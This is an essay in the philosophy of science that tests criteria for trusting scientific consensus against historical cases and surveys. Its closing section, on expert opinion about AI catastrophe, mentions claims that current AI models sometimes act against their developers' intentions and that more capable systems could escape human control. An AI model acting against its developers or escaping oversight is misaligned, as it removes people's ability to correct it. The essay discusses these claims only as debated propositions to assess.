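So the claim that Bendectin does not greatly increase birth defects has held up, at least for the two-ingredient version, and Miller was wrong to withhold support from it. Whether the drug has a very small effect is still unknown.

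### If failing doesn't mean false

Miller anticipated this outcome. As he defines it, a failing grade does not mean that the claim is false, so by that standard he made no mistake. He adds that the courts may have ruled correctly on Bendectin even though they should not have cited the consensus.

In a courtroom this answer works fairly well, because plaintiffs have to prove their case. The manufacturer argued that a drug is the probable cause of an injury only if it more than doubles the risk. For a relative risk R above 1, the share of exposed cases due to the drug is roughly

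(R − 1) / R,

which is one half when R is 2. Even at 1.48, the top of the range for limb defects, it would be about 32%. A judge could have ruled for the company on that basis without mentioning any consensus. But the judge would first have had to decide that epidemiology deserved more trust than the animal studies, which is the kind of scientific question that sends judges to a consensus in the first place.

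The answer also has a less obvious drawback. If passing the criteria makes a claim more likely to be true, then failing them must make it less likely. Suppose 80% of the claims that scientists agree on are true, half of the agreed claims pass, and 95% of those that pass are true. Then 65% of those that fail are true. A judge who learned that the Bendectin consensus had failed would have lowered their confidence in it from 80% to 65%, even though it was probably right.

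Miller also assumes that the person using his criteria has no other way to find out whether the claim is true, so a failing grade leaves that person with almost no guidance. The sociologist Harry Collins asked what policymakers should do if they don't follow the experts, and suggested asking their mothers or flipping a coin. Miller replies that they can check whether the consensus is knowledge based and defer to it only if it is, but this doesn't tell them what to do if it isn't.

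Pregnant women and their doctors had to decide how to deal with nausea and vomiting. Hospital admissions for these symptoms rose from 7 per 1,000 live births in 1974–80 to 15 or 16 in 1981–87, according to Slaughter and colleagues. The rise began before Bendectin left the market, so its withdrawal can't explain all of it, but going without an effective drug is harmful too. When a conclusion fails the criteria, it would be useful to ask whether the missing evidence could plausibly reverse it. For Bendectin, the missing evidence was mainly more animal experiments, and it is hard to see how they could have outweighed studies of more than 13,000 women who had taken the drug.

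## Has a consensus that met strict criteria ever been overturned?

Two assessors could disagree about Bendectin partly because Miller's criteria set no numerical threshold. Vickers (2022) sets one in *What is future-proof science?*, which argues that a claim will last as long as science does if the relevant community is large, international and diverse and at least 95% of it would call the claim a scientific fact. He says that no claim meeting these conditions has ever been overturned, despite enormous opportunity for it to happen.

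Durham University's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* explains that the 95% who agree must also be willing to state the claim unambiguously and without caveats. Unlike Miller, Vickers has no separate test of the evidence. He thinks a large and varied community agrees this strongly only when the evidence is massive, so the agreement can replace an assessment of the evidence that no individual could carry out.

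Narrowly worded claims are less likely to be overturned, but they also give a decision-maker less information. Vickers's 30 examples of established facts are narrow. One is that smoking causes cancer, which leaves out how it does so. Another is that the air contained more carbon dioxide in 2020 than at any time in the past three million years. When Harker objected to human-caused climate change as an example, Vickers answered that it was not on the list.

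### Candidates for a counterexample

Apart from the belief in fixed continents, the best-known candidate is nineteenth-century physics. Physicists were very confident in classical mechanics before relativity and quantum theory replaced it. Vickers replies that their community was not diverse enough to count, because it was a small number of wealthy white men from a few Western countries. He told a student newspaper that this was "sort of a cheeky way to rule that case out" (McAllister, *Peter Vickers on future-proof, facts and public policy*).

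His second reply is that a more diverse community might not have reached 95%. He cites studies suggesting that men tend to be less cautious than women. But those studies are about investors and attitudes to risk, so they are weak evidence of what a mixed group of physicists would have said about Newton's laws in 1890.

Making the conditions stricter is legitimate, because Vickers claims only that they are sufficient, so many facts may fail them. But if nineteenth-century physics fails because its community was male, wealthy and Western, so does nearly every science before the late twentieth century. Few false claims could then have met the conditions early enough for anyone to have exposed them since, so the opportunity for a counterexample was not so enormous. The stricter standard also threatens Vickers's best success, plate tectonics. The geologists who accepted it around 1970 were mostly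 men from rich countries too, and by the time their field was much more diverse, instruments were already measuring the continents' movement.

The mistaken forecast that ozone losses would be slow and modest clearly fails the no-hedging requirement, because the scientists who made it gave ranges and kept revising them. The mistaken belief that the stomach is sterile is harder to rule out as an overturned consensus. Physicians in many countries held it in 1980, but nobody asked them whether it was an established fact, so it is unknown whether 95% would have said yes.

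The human chromosome count is an even harder case for Vickers. In 1923 the American zoologist Theophilus Painter settled on 48 chromosomes, and textbooks gave that number as fact for three decades. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, working in Sweden, used a better way of spreading the chromosomes apart and counted 46. They mentioned that colleagues had recently interrupted a study because they could not find all 48. Vickers could again say that the community lacked diversity, but it is hard to see how the researchers' sex or nationality would have changed the count, since they needed a better technique.

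None of these cases refutes the rule, because nobody can show that 95% of the relevant scientists would have called the claim a fact. Nobody can show this for the cases that seem to support the rule either. In a field of 200 specialists, 95% agreement allows 10 dissenters and 94% allows 12, and historians cannot detect a difference of two private opinions from archives. For present-day claims, Vickers suggests checking whether specialists still debate the matter at conferences and in journals. Historians can do the same for past claims, but they will learn only whether there was much open dissent.

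Diversity is no easier to measure. The philosopher Nicola Mößner asked when a community is diverse enough. Vickers answers that the question doesn't arise for a sufficient condition, and that common sense can recognize obvious failures, such as the community of flat-Earth believers. But anyone relying on the rule has to know that a community has passed, and that seems to require some idea of how much diversity is enough.

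Inmaculada de Melo-Martín suspected that the reasoning was circular, since it uses reliable claims to determine how much diversity a community needs and then uses diversity to determine which claims are reliable. Vickers avoids this by using facts that people can confirm in another way, such as continental drift. This is a good answer but a partial one, because finding the minimum diversity also requires cases in which fairly diverse communities agreed on something false, and he says that history contains none.

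### Why should 95% agreement indicate truth?

If scientists can reach near-unanimity through fashion or pressure, the absence of overturned cases so far may be luck. Vickers mainly answers that science rewards criticism, so any remaining doubts would produce more than 5% dissent. But he grants that pressures to conform are strong, perhaps stronger today than in the past. According to Alai's *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, Vickers finally gives up on a full explanation and relies on the historical record alone.

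Mario Alai, a philosopher of science, tries to supply the missing explanation. He thinks it must cover both which good reasons could produce a 95% consensus and why bad reasons could not. He mostly addresses the first question.

Alai's main example is the discovery of Neptune. In the 1840s John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory to predict where an unknown planet would be, and the prediction was right to within a degree. A window of one degree either way covers 2 of the 360 degrees in a circle, so a random guess would have had a 1/180 chance of success. Alai concludes that the hypotheses behind the prediction were true with a probability of 1 − 1/180, or about 99.4%.

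This confuses two probabilities. The figure of 1/180 is the chance of success if the hypotheses were false, not the chance that they were false given the success. To get from one to the other, a prior probability is needed. Suppose the hypotheses had a 1% chance of being true beforehand and would certainly have led to the right prediction if true. Their probability after the discovery is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/180),

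which is about 65%. That is an impressive rise from 1%, but it is well short of certainty. Alai argues that his method avoids priors because scientists look for true hypotheses and have reliable ways of finding them. How reliable those ways are is close to what the prior was meant to express.

Alai draws a more cautious conclusion, that a 95% consensus shows only that a claim is at least partly true. A false theory can make correct predictions because part of it is true, just as someone who believes that all swans are white will be right about the swans in Urbino. Usually nobody can tell in advance which part of a theory is responsible for its success. Alai's conclusion is easier to defend than Vickers's rule but much less useful, since the acid theory of ulcers was also partly true and a patient in 1980 needed to know which part was false.

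### A ten-second survey of scientists

Current scientific opinion, at least, can be measured, and Vickers has proposed an institute to do it. In his first attempt, he asked colleagues about the statement that grass is green, expecting them to agree, but they argued about whether color belongs to objects or to perception, according to Coda Story.

The next attempt used a more scientific statement, that science has established "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes Covid-19. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. In June 2023 the team invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries, nearly all through an email from someone at their own institution. The survey consisted of that one statement, with five possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Within a month 6,807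 people had answered, a response rate of 33.9%, compared with what the team puts at between 7% and 25% for similar surveys.

Overall, 93.2% of respondents to Vickers's survey agreed with the claim. This is below his threshold for established fact, although he treats the claim as a model example of one.

Late answers explain some of the shortfall. Agreement was 95.2% after 4,505 responses, which implies that only about 89% of the remaining 2,302 respondents agreed. If the scientists who never replied had answered like these latecomers, agreement among everyone invited would have been about 91%. A survey with a lower response rate could therefore report a stronger consensus because the most convinced people answer first. Lack of expertise doesn't explain the shortfall, since 93.5% of physicists agreed.

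Wording had a larger effect. At Argentina's national research council only 78% agreed, far below the threshold. Six months later the team tried a Spanish sentence meaning "Scientific evidence shows us that COVID-19 is caused by a virus", and 142 of the 143 people who replied agreed, well above the threshold. The researchers suspect that the original phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" sounded awkward in Spanish, and that scientists who knew the question came from a philosopher thought it was testing their philosophical care. The second statement also seems slightly weaker, so the two results don't measure quite the same thing.

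Other choices include whether to drop neutral answers and whether to count "strongly agree" double. Vickers and colleagues say it would be reasonable to call "Have health scientists reached a 95% agreement?" a bad question. They recommend using the 93% as a baseline, so a similarly worded survey on human-caused warming, for example, would not need to exceed it to indicate a solid consensus.

This is sensible, but it changes the rule. The original threshold rested on the historical claim that nothing above 95% has been overturned, and no such claim supports a baseline of 93% on a particular questionnaire. The baseline also shows only how an accepted fact scores. Nobody knows how a mistaken consensus would score, because no one sent this questionnaire to cytologists in 1950. A false belief that everybody took for granted might have scored as well as the cause of Covid.

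The team also left scientists working in industry out of the sample, mostly because their addresses are hard to find. This gap matters for Miller's criteria because, on a question about a drug or a chemical, the agreement or dissent of industry scientists would be evidence about diversity of interests.

A later round used the same method with astrobiologists in February 2024. Of the 1,176 who received the emails, 44.6% answered, and 86.5% of those agreed that at least basic life probably exists somewhere beyond Earth. This shows that experts can agree very widely without direct evidence, since nobody has found such life, although they agreed only that it is likely, not that it is a fact. Between August and October 2023, the team had expanded its network from 30 to 80 institutions, with about 50,000 scientists. In January 2025 its organizers were still looking for permanent funding, according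 to Linköping University (2025).

### Claims below the threshold

Most questions that matter to policy have not reached 95% agreement. Strictly, the rule implies nothing about them, because it gives a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. In the interview with Bacevic and Vickers, Vickers calls agreement of around 80% weak and 90 or 95% strong, but he attaches no probability of truth to these levels. He gives the theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs as an example of a claim that is close to becoming a fact but isn't one yet.

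Vickers still thinks such claims can guide action. Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers launches new book identifying future proof science* (2022) reports his advice that governments can sensibly base policy on ideas that meet most of the criteria. He also told McAllister that if 75% of experts expected global warming to pass 1.5 °C, and the consequences were very bad, that might be reason enough to act. This is plausible, but the argument depends mostly on how bad the consequences would be. The historical record he relies on covers claims with more than 95% agreement, so it doesn't show how often claims with 75% agreement turn out to be true.

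### Oreskes's other cases

In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), Oreskes looks at continental drift and four other episodes in which science seems to have gone wrong. She uses them to support her own questions about how a scientific community works. The scores below are a new application of Miller's definitions.

In 1873 Edward Clarke, a Boston physician who had taught at Harvard, published a book arguing that higher education damages women's health and fertility. He reasoned that the body has a limited supply of energy, so energy spent on study is not available for the reproductive organs. He supported this with seven cases. Mary Putnam Jacobi, a physician in New York, collected information from 268 women and concluded that healthy women did not need to rest during menstruation. Clarke's book sold very well, but it is doubtful that there was a consensus for his theory. The theory fails on consilience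 because it rested on an analogy and a few patients. It also fails on diversity because the doctors who promoted it were nearly all men, many of whom opposed educating women alongside them.

Eugenics had far more scientific support. In the 1910s and 1920s many biologists thought that "feeblemindedness" was inherited and that governments could reduce it by sterilizing people, and American states eventually sterilized about 60,000. The term had no stable meaning, so calibration was poor. There was also a published objection that needed only arithmetic. Suppose a trait appears only in people with two copies of a gene, and none of them has children. The frequency q of the gene then falls after n generations to

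q / (1 + nq).

If 1 person in 100 has a recessive trait, preventing everyone with the trait from having children would take about 306 generations, or roughly 8,000 years, to reduce it to 1 in 100,000. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917. Other scientists, including the anthropologist Franz Boas and later the geneticists J.B.S. Haldane and Hermann Muller, attacked the eugenics movement's claims about class and race. Because scientists of that standing dissented, there was no consensus in Miller's sense by the 1930s, and probably not before.

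The contraceptive pill is a more recent example. Women had reported since the 1960s that it made them depressed, and Oreskes argues that doctors discounted these reports because they were subjective. In a 2016 study of just over a million Danish women by Charlotte Skovlund and colleagues, those on the combined pill were 23% more likely than non-users to start taking antidepressants, and those on the progestogen-only pill were 34% more likely. Women who use the pill may differ from others in ways that affect depression, so the study doesn't prove that the pill is the cause. But it suggests that doctors had set aside evidence worth investigating, which is a failure of consilience. It is unclear, however, how many doctors would have said that the pill does not cause depression.

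Dental floss is hardly a case of scientific error, because dentists' consensus was thinly supported but nobody has shown that it was wrong. In 2016 the Associated Press reported that there was little good evidence for flossing, and that the US government had dropped its recommendation from the national dietary guidelines. A 2011 Cochrane review had found 12 trials, which provided some evidence that flossing reduces gum inflammation but no evidence about tooth decay. Oreskes points out that short, small trials could not have detected most of the benefit.

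| Claim | Was there a consensus? | Criteria in trouble | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study damages women's fertility, 1870s | Doubtful | Consilience and diversity | Overturned |
| Sterilization would soon make "feeblemindedness" rare, 1920s | Probably not | Calibration and consilience | Overturned |
| The pill does not cause depression, before 2016 | Unclear | Consilience | Disputed |
| Flossing protects teeth and gums | Yes, among dentists | Consilience | Not overturned |

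None of the four cases is a counterexample to Vickers, and Miller's criteria would not have wrongly passed any of them. But they support Vickers and Miller only weakly, because the two claims that were most clearly overturned had critics at the time whose work anyone could have read.

### Counting reversals

People who argue from famous mistakes choose which mistakes to discuss. A fairer method is to list claims without regard to whether they held up, then check what happened to them. Medicine provides the best material because its committees write down their conclusions and later revise them.

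Mark Neuman and colleagues (2014), in *JAMA*, checked whether 619 recommendations of the highest grade in American heart disease guidelines reappeared in the next edition. Vinay Prasad and colleagues (2013), in *A Decade of Reversal*, searched ten years of *The New England Journal of Medicine* for articles that tested a practice already in use. Thierry Poynard and colleagues (2002), in *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, asked experts to judge old conclusions about two liver diseases. Outside medicine, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi (2013), in *The Pessimistic Induction*, drew theories at random from scientific reference works.

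| Study | Claims followed | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Neuman and colleagues | 619 top-grade recommendations, 1998–2007 | 80% kept, 9% downgraded or reversed, 11% omitted |
| Prasad and colleagues | 363 tests of established practices, 2001–2010 | 40% reversed, 38% reaffirmed, 22% inconclusive |
| Poynard and colleagues | 474 conclusions on hepatitis and cirrhosis, 1945–1999 | 60% still considered true, 19% obsolete, 21% false |
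| Mizrahi | 40 scientific theories | Roughly 70% accepted, 15% abandoned, the rest debated |

The 40% in Prasad's study is not the share of medical practices that are wrong, because researchers tend to run trials of practices they doubt, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results. Neuman's figure of 9% is closer to what an outsider would want to know, but it covers only one revision, usually within a decade or so. Some of the recommendations dropped in the revision may also have been wrong, while others had become too obvious to print.

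None of these researchers came close to recording all three of Miller's criteria, and none measured what share of specialists agreed. A top-grade recommendation reflects the judgment of a committee, which may not match that of the profession. Neuman and colleagues did record the type of evidence, which comes closest to testing consilience. The next edition kept about 90% of the recommendations based on several randomized trials, 81% of those based on a single trial or observational studies, and 74% of those based on expert opinion. Agreement within a committee was therefore a poorer guide to which recommendations would last when its members had little evidence beyond their own opinions. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because a new committee may drop an opinion-based recommendation simply because its members hold a different opinion.

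Mizrahi's sample is the only one that extends beyond medicine, but it probably overstates how often scientific theories survive, because modern reference books give more space to theories still in use than to abandoned ones. A better sample would come from textbooks of, say, 1900 or 1950, with the claims chosen before anyone checked which had survived.

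## How much do the historical cases prove?

The five cases contain ten separate claims, several of them graded at more than one date. In the table, "right" means a claim passed and later research confirmed it, or it failed and later research overturned it. Borderline claims count as "unclear". "Barely" means partly met but close to unmet. Except in the row giving Miller's own verdict, the grades are new applications of his definitions.

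| Claim | As of | Calibration | Consilience | Diversity | Later verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continents do not move (American geologists) | 1930 | Met | Partly | Unmet | Overturned | Right |
| The same | 1950 | Met | Unmet | Unmet | Overturned | Right |
| Moving plates carry the continents | 1970 | Met | Met | Partly | Confirmed | Unclear |
| Acid causes ulcers and infection plays no important part | 1960 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly overturned | Unclear |
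| The same | 1980 | Met | Barely | Partly | Mostly overturned | Unclear |
| CFCs reduce ozone | 1976, 1984 | Met | Partly | Partly | Confirmed | Unclear |
| The same | 1988 | Met | Met | Partly | Confirmed | Unclear |
| Ozone losses will be slow and modest | 1984 | Met | Barely | Partly | Overturned | Unclear |
| CFC chlorine causes the Antarctic hole | 1988 | Met | Met | Partly | Confirmed | Unclear |
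| More CO₂ will noticeably warm the climate | 1979 | Met | Partly | Partly | Confirmed | Unclear |
| Human influence on the climate is discernible | 1995 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Confirmed | Unclear |
| People cause most recent warming | 2007 | Met | Met | Partly | Upheld in the same field | Unclear |
| The same | Today | Met | Met | Met | Too early | Unclear |
| Bendectin does not greatly increase birth defects (Miller) | 1980s | Not graded | Unmet | Unmet | Confirmed | Wrongly withheld |
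| The same (new grades) | 1989 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Confirmed | Unclear |

The criteria never wrongly passed a claim, but this is limited evidence that they work, because only one row is a full pass and that case is too recent to judge. The two rows marked "right" are for the same agreement at dates twenty years apart.

Most of the result depends on how an assessor treats borderline grades, and Miller doesn't say where to set the threshold for passing. Accepting borderline claims gets ten rows right but wrongly passes three (the two on ulcers and the ozone forecast). Rejecting them wrongly passes none, but gets only five rows right and wrongly withholds support from nine.

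Apparent consilience accounted for most of the separation between claims that held up and claims that were overturned. Four of the ten claims fully met it at some date, and all four have held up so far. None of the three overturned claims ever met it. Social calibration was almost useless for telling true claims from false ones, since four of the five rows on overturned claims met it, about the same share as among the other rows. Eleven of the 15 rows partly met social diversity. This criterion made a difference to one correct result, since the American geologists of 1930 would have been borderline without it.

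Even the pattern for consilience could be luck. Suppose someone handed out the four "met" grades at random among the ten claims, seven of which have held up. The chance that all four would go to those seven is

C(7, 4) / C(10, 4) = 35 / 210,

or one in six.

### Grading with the answer in hand

Whoever gave these grades already knew which claims had failed. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) studied how knowing an outcome affects judgment. Some people read a short passage about a historical or clinical event and estimated how likely each of four possible outcomes was. Others read the same passage with an added sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had happened. The outcomes were mutually exclusive, so three of the four groups given an outcome were given a false one. People who had been given an outcome tended to think it had been likely all along, an effect now called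 hindsight bias.

Fischhoff also asked his readers how relevant each fact in the passage was. A historian makes much the same judgment when deciding whether Palmer's choice of stain should have worried anyone in 1954.

The effect doesn't always replicate. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study. One, by Chen and colleagues (2021), succeeded with 890 participants, and the other two failed. Chen's team also successfully repeated a 1977 experiment on how people judge scientific results once they know them. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists 608 participants and an average effect of 0.4 standard deviations for that replication. In a related experiment with only 20 participants, people rated the same decision more favorably when it had turned out well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations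 of Decision Quality*, by Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, repeated that experiment with 692 participants.

Hindsight probably distorted the consilience grades more than any others in the table. Both "barely" grades went to claims that later failed. In 1984 the claim that CFCs reduce ozone and the forecast of small losses came from the same models, but only the forecast lost marks for what the models left out. One reason to grade them differently is that the omission affected the size of the losses more than their existence, but a scorer who had never heard of the ozone hole might not have thought of that.

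The best reply is that the grades rest on dated documents. Anyone can check that Freedberg and Barron recommended a silver stain in 1940, or that Molina and Rowland wrote in 1974 that their calculations covered only reactions between gases. This answers the charge that the scorer used later evidence, but it doesn't fully answer Fischhoff's objection, because a cutoff date can't control how much weight the scorer gives a warning that was one of many in the journals at the time.

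### Famous cases

Continental drift and ulcers are famous partly because they make good stories, so we shouldn't expect them to be typical. In *The Dilemma of Case Studies*, Pitt (2001) argued that philosophers of science face a problem however they use cases. If they choose a case because it illustrates their point, they may have made the history fit. If they start from the case, they can't reasonably generalize from one example, or even from two or three. Pitt concluded that even very good case studies don't support philosophical claims.

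A long dispute about scientific realism shows the danger of generalizing from selected cases. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that a theory's success is a poor sign of its truth, and he listed past theories that had been successful but, by present standards, described things that don't exist. James McAllister (2018), in *Using History as Evidence in Philosophy of Science*, counts thirteen theories on the list and points out that they could be outliers. Even if Laudan was right about every one, success and truth could still be strongly correlated across science as a whole. McAllister also cites Ludwig Fahrbach's objection that, because science has grown exponentially, the examples come from the earliest tenth of all scientific work.

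The cases in the table are mostly more recent than Laudan's, but they aren't a random sample either. They are also unusually easy to grade. Industries or well-known critics fought over ozone, warming and Bendectin, so there is a good record of the contrary evidence and of how scientists answered it. An assessor would have much less to go on when judging an uncontroversial consensus in a field like soil chemistry.

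Bolinska and Martin (2019) respond to this sort of worry in *Negotiating History* by arguing that other ways of gathering knowledge suffer from bias too. The Extinct blog post *Doing History & Philosophy of Science like Paleontology* (2017) also argues that philosophers gave up too quickly on cases as evidence. How much the selection of cases matters depends on what one wants to learn. A notorious failure is a fair place to look for a counterexample, since the criteria would be in serious doubt if they had passed it. But a handful of notorious failures can't show how often false claims pass the criteria.

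### Cases that helped to build the criteria

Miller used the ulcer story in his argument against Tucker, and the global warming debate was one of his reasons for proposing the criteria. He illustrated varied evidence with lawsuits in which courts hear from both toxicologists and epidemiologists, and the Bendectin litigation was of that kind. So three of the five cases are close to material that shaped or motivated the criteria, and the criteria get little credit for fitting them.

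In Miller's defense, he doesn't seem to have adjusted the criteria until they gave the right answers. The criteria do rather badly on the ulcer case, which he never graded, and that would be odd if he had fitted them to it. On Bendectin, he sided against the claim that most later evidence supports.

A strict tester would still set these three cases aside, leaving only drift and ozone. Drift is not entirely independent either, because Miller was trying to meet a challenge from Miriam Solomon, who had studied that case closely.

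The same problem is worse for the idea that consilience is the criterion to watch. That idea came from looking at these grades, so they can't also confirm it.

### Confirmed by whom?

When people call an old scientific claim confirmed, they often mean that scientists still believe it. But a later consensus can also be wrong, so using it to judge an earlier one partly assumes what the test is meant to find out. This is a serious problem for the claim that people have caused most of the recent warming. It is a milder one for Bendectin, because the later studies were again observational and didn't quite agree.

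The best reply is to prefer verdicts that rely on evidence the original scientists didn't have. GPS receivers record the movement of continents regardless of what anyone believes about plate tectonics. The amount of ozone-depleting gas over Antarctica has fallen since countries phased out CFCs. Antibiotics stop most ulcers from coming back. The planet has warmed about as much as the models of the 1970s implied. People still have to interpret this evidence, but they can do so without repeating the reasoning that led to the original agreement. By this standard, seven of the ten claims have a verdict worth relying on.

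### An earlier attempt to test theories of science

Philosophers have tried to test general claims about science on a larger scale than this. Laudan, Donovan and colleagues wrote in *Mudança científica* that they wanted to check more thoroughly what recent theories of scientific change imply about the historical record. In the 1980s Laudan's team at Virginia Polytechnic Institute collected some 250 hypotheses from the writings of Thomas Kuhn, Paul Feyerabend, Imre Lakatos and Laudan himself. Arthur Donovan, Larry Laudan and Rachel Laudan then commissioned historians and philosophers to test 32 of them.

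Cushing (1989), in *The justification and selection of scientific theories*, found the program's basic idea appealing but doubted that it made sense to test so many separate statements taken from a few philosophers' work. According to a post on Extinct, people had effectively abandoned the program by 2017, as far as the post's author knew.

McAllister thinks the team used the wrong method. Nearly all 32 hypotheses were claims that two things vary together, for instance that younger scientists accept a new theory sooner than older ones. Detailed histories are good for coming up with such hypotheses, but testing them requires a few facts about many cases.

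McAllister gives an example of how to test a historical hypothesis, in this case that older scientists resist new theories more than younger ones do. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond looked at 67 British scientists who were adults when Darwin published *The Origin of Species* in 1859 and were still alive ten years later. They recorded each scientist's age in 1859 and at the earliest sign that he accepted evolution. Those who accepted it by 1869 had been 39.6 years old on average in 1859, and those who didn't had been 48.1. But age explained less than a tenth of the variation, and among those who accepted evolution, the older scientists changed their minds as quickly as the younger ones. C. E. Perrin, a contributor to Laudan's program, did a similar study of how 69 chemists in eighteenth-century France responded to the oxygen theory of combustion, and also found against the hypothesis.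 McAllister remarks that Perrin's chapter appeared as a "case study" although it was an ordinary quantitative study.

Miller's claim is of the same type, since it says that meeting the criteria correlates with resting on knowledge. If McAllister is right, five detailed histories can suggest that consilience matters most but can't test that idea. John Snow's work on cholera in London in the 1850s, which McAllister uses as a model, had both stages. Snow first studied a few people closely and began to suspect the water. Then he collected a couple of facts about each of many Londoners and compared households with different water supplies.

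Kinzel, in *Narrative and Evidence*, thinks individual histories can do somewhat more. She thinks they can provide new information, force people to revise their beliefs and lend a philosophical claim some support. The ulcer case forced such a revision by showing that a field can stop testing its consensus without clearly violating any of Miller's criteria.

According to Kinzel, histories usually can't settle a dispute between rival philosophical views. Her example is Geoffrey Cantor and Steven Shapin, two historians who wrote about the nineteenth-century debates over phrenology in Edinburgh. Both worked carefully from a wide range of sources, and both accounts were consistent. Cantor complained that Shapin hadn't explained how social conflict could produce scientific beliefs, while Shapin complained that Cantor had left out the social side. Each judged the other by a standard the other didn't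 accept. The dispute over Bendectin is similar. Miller and his critic Schachtman disagree about whether a field with good human data also needs conclusive animal data, and the history of the lawsuits can't settle that question.

*The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved*, Richard Burian's reply to Pitt, defends case studies, but not as tests of universal claims. Kinzel reports that Burian allows limited generalizations from them about the standards of a particular area of research. Pitt thought a historical study was useful only if it followed a scientific problem from its origin to its fate. Grading a case at several dates is a small step toward doing that.

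### How many cases would be enough?

Suppose an assessor draws k past consensuses at random and the criteria sort all of them correctly. If their true success rate is p, the chance of such a run is pᵏ. The lowest rate that would still produce the run at least 5% of the time is

p = 0.05^(1/k),

which is called the 95% lower bound.

| Cases, all sorted correctly | Lower bound on the true success rate |
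|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |

Setting aside the cases that Miller may have had in mind leaves two. Four claims fully met the consilience criterion and held up. Neither number is enough to show that the criteria do better than a coin toss, which would sort half the cases correctly. A single mistake would greatly raise the number of correct results an assessor needs to reach the 95% bound, to 92 out of 93.

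These bounds are also too generous for the historical cases. The formula assumes random and independent draws, but the two ozone claims of 1988, for example, relied on many of the same measurements.

### What a pass is worth

How far a pass should change someone's mind depends on two rates, the share of true claims that meet the criteria and the share of false claims that do. Take a person who is 70% confident in a claim because scientists agree on it. (The number is only an illustration.) If true claims meet the criteria 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time, then after a pass the person's confidence should be

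(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2),

or about 90%. If false claims meet the criteria half the time, the 0.2 becomes 0.5 and the answer drops to about 79%. A claim that *fails* should leave the person at about 37% with the first set of rates and 48% with the second.

The strength of a pass as evidence depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If stricter grading of diversity halved both rates, fewer claims would pass, but each pass would be just as strong evidence as before.

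It would be very useful to know how often false claims pass, but the historical cases provide little evidence of this. They include three overturned claims, none of which fully met the consilience criterion. If false claims met it 20% of the time, the probability that all three would fail it would be 0.8³, or 51%. If they met it half the time, the probability would be 0.5³, or 12.5%. The result favors the lower rate by about four to one, which is some evidence but far from enough to rule out the higher rate. Fourteen overturned claims, none of which met the criterion, would put the rate below 20% with 95% confidence.

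### A blind test

In *Cliometric Metatheory* (1992), the psychologist Paul Meehl proposed studying the history of science the way insurers study accidents, with random samples and statistics. He recommended starting from standard textbooks and treatises, and choosing middle-sized theories over famous revolutions such as Darwin's or Einstein's. His examples of suitable theories include continental drift and how chlorophyll works.

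Meehl suggested starting small. A researcher would take about a dozen theories from different sciences, compute an index of how well each had performed over time, and check whether the index predicted which theories survived in the textbooks. Meehl would have given up his index if the correlation was negligible. He also wanted to compare the index with what scientists had said at the time and with how today's scientists rate the old evidence. Faust and Meehl (1992), in *Using scientific methods to resolve questions*, also called for better ways to sample the historical record.

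Textbook survival has the weakness of any verdict that relies on later opinion. But the general approach could be adapted to Miller's criteria as follows:

1. One team lists claims that textbooks and review articles of, say, 1950 and 1970 present as settled, and draws from the list at random. Overturned claims may be rare, so the team keeps drawing until it has a few dozen of them. That distorts the share of true claims in the sample, but not the rates at which true and false claims pass.
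2. A second team puts together a dossier on each claim, with nothing later than the as-of date. It has to follow a fixed rule, such as taking every paper cited in the three latest reviews plus a random selection from the main journals. Otherwise somebody who knows that Palmer was wrong will make sure to include the paper about the silver stain. The dossier also lists the researchers' employers, funders and countries.
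3. Scorers from outside the field grade the dossiers without knowing what happened. They report any claim they recognize, and the organizers drop those grades. Hardly any doctor could grade the ulcer case this way, which is another reason to prefer obscure claims.
4. At least three scorers grade each dossier separately, so that the organizers can measure how often they disagree.
5. A rule fixed in advance turns the grades into a result. Meehl cites some 175 studies comparing expert judgment with simple formulas or tables, in which the experts almost never predicted better.
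6. A separate team that hasn't seen the grades decides which claims held up, and prefers new kinds of measurement to later opinion.

The organizers could also borrow Fischhoff's method and tell some scorers how a case ended, whether the ending is true or false. The difference in grades would show how much hindsight affects the scoring. They should also compare the criteria with a simpler measure, such as the share of specialists who agreed. Grading three criteria would be unnecessary if the simpler measure predicted just as well.

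Some published studies use parts of this design. Hull's team and Perrin treated every scientist in their samples alike, but they knew how the disputes had ended and were studying the effect of age, not the reliability of a consensus. Mizrahi drew scientific theories at random but didn't grade the support for them.

Neuman's study of heart disease guidelines comes closer in one respect. The committees labeled the type of evidence behind each recommendation when they issued it, so hindsight could not have influenced the labels.

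## Does expert opinion on AI catastrophe meet the criteria?

Hindsight can't distort the grades for AI catastrophe, because nobody yet knows whether one will happen. An AI catastrophe here means human extinction or similarly severe and lasting harm caused by AI systems. Public debate tends to run together three claims that need separate scores:

- Current AI models sometimes act against their developers' intentions.
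- Much more capable systems could escape human control.
- An AI catastrophe has a particular probability by a particular date.

Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, or accept both and still put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand. The grades below are a new application of Miller's definitions, as of early December 2026.

### What the surveys found

The best-known figures come from 2023, when the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. It asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

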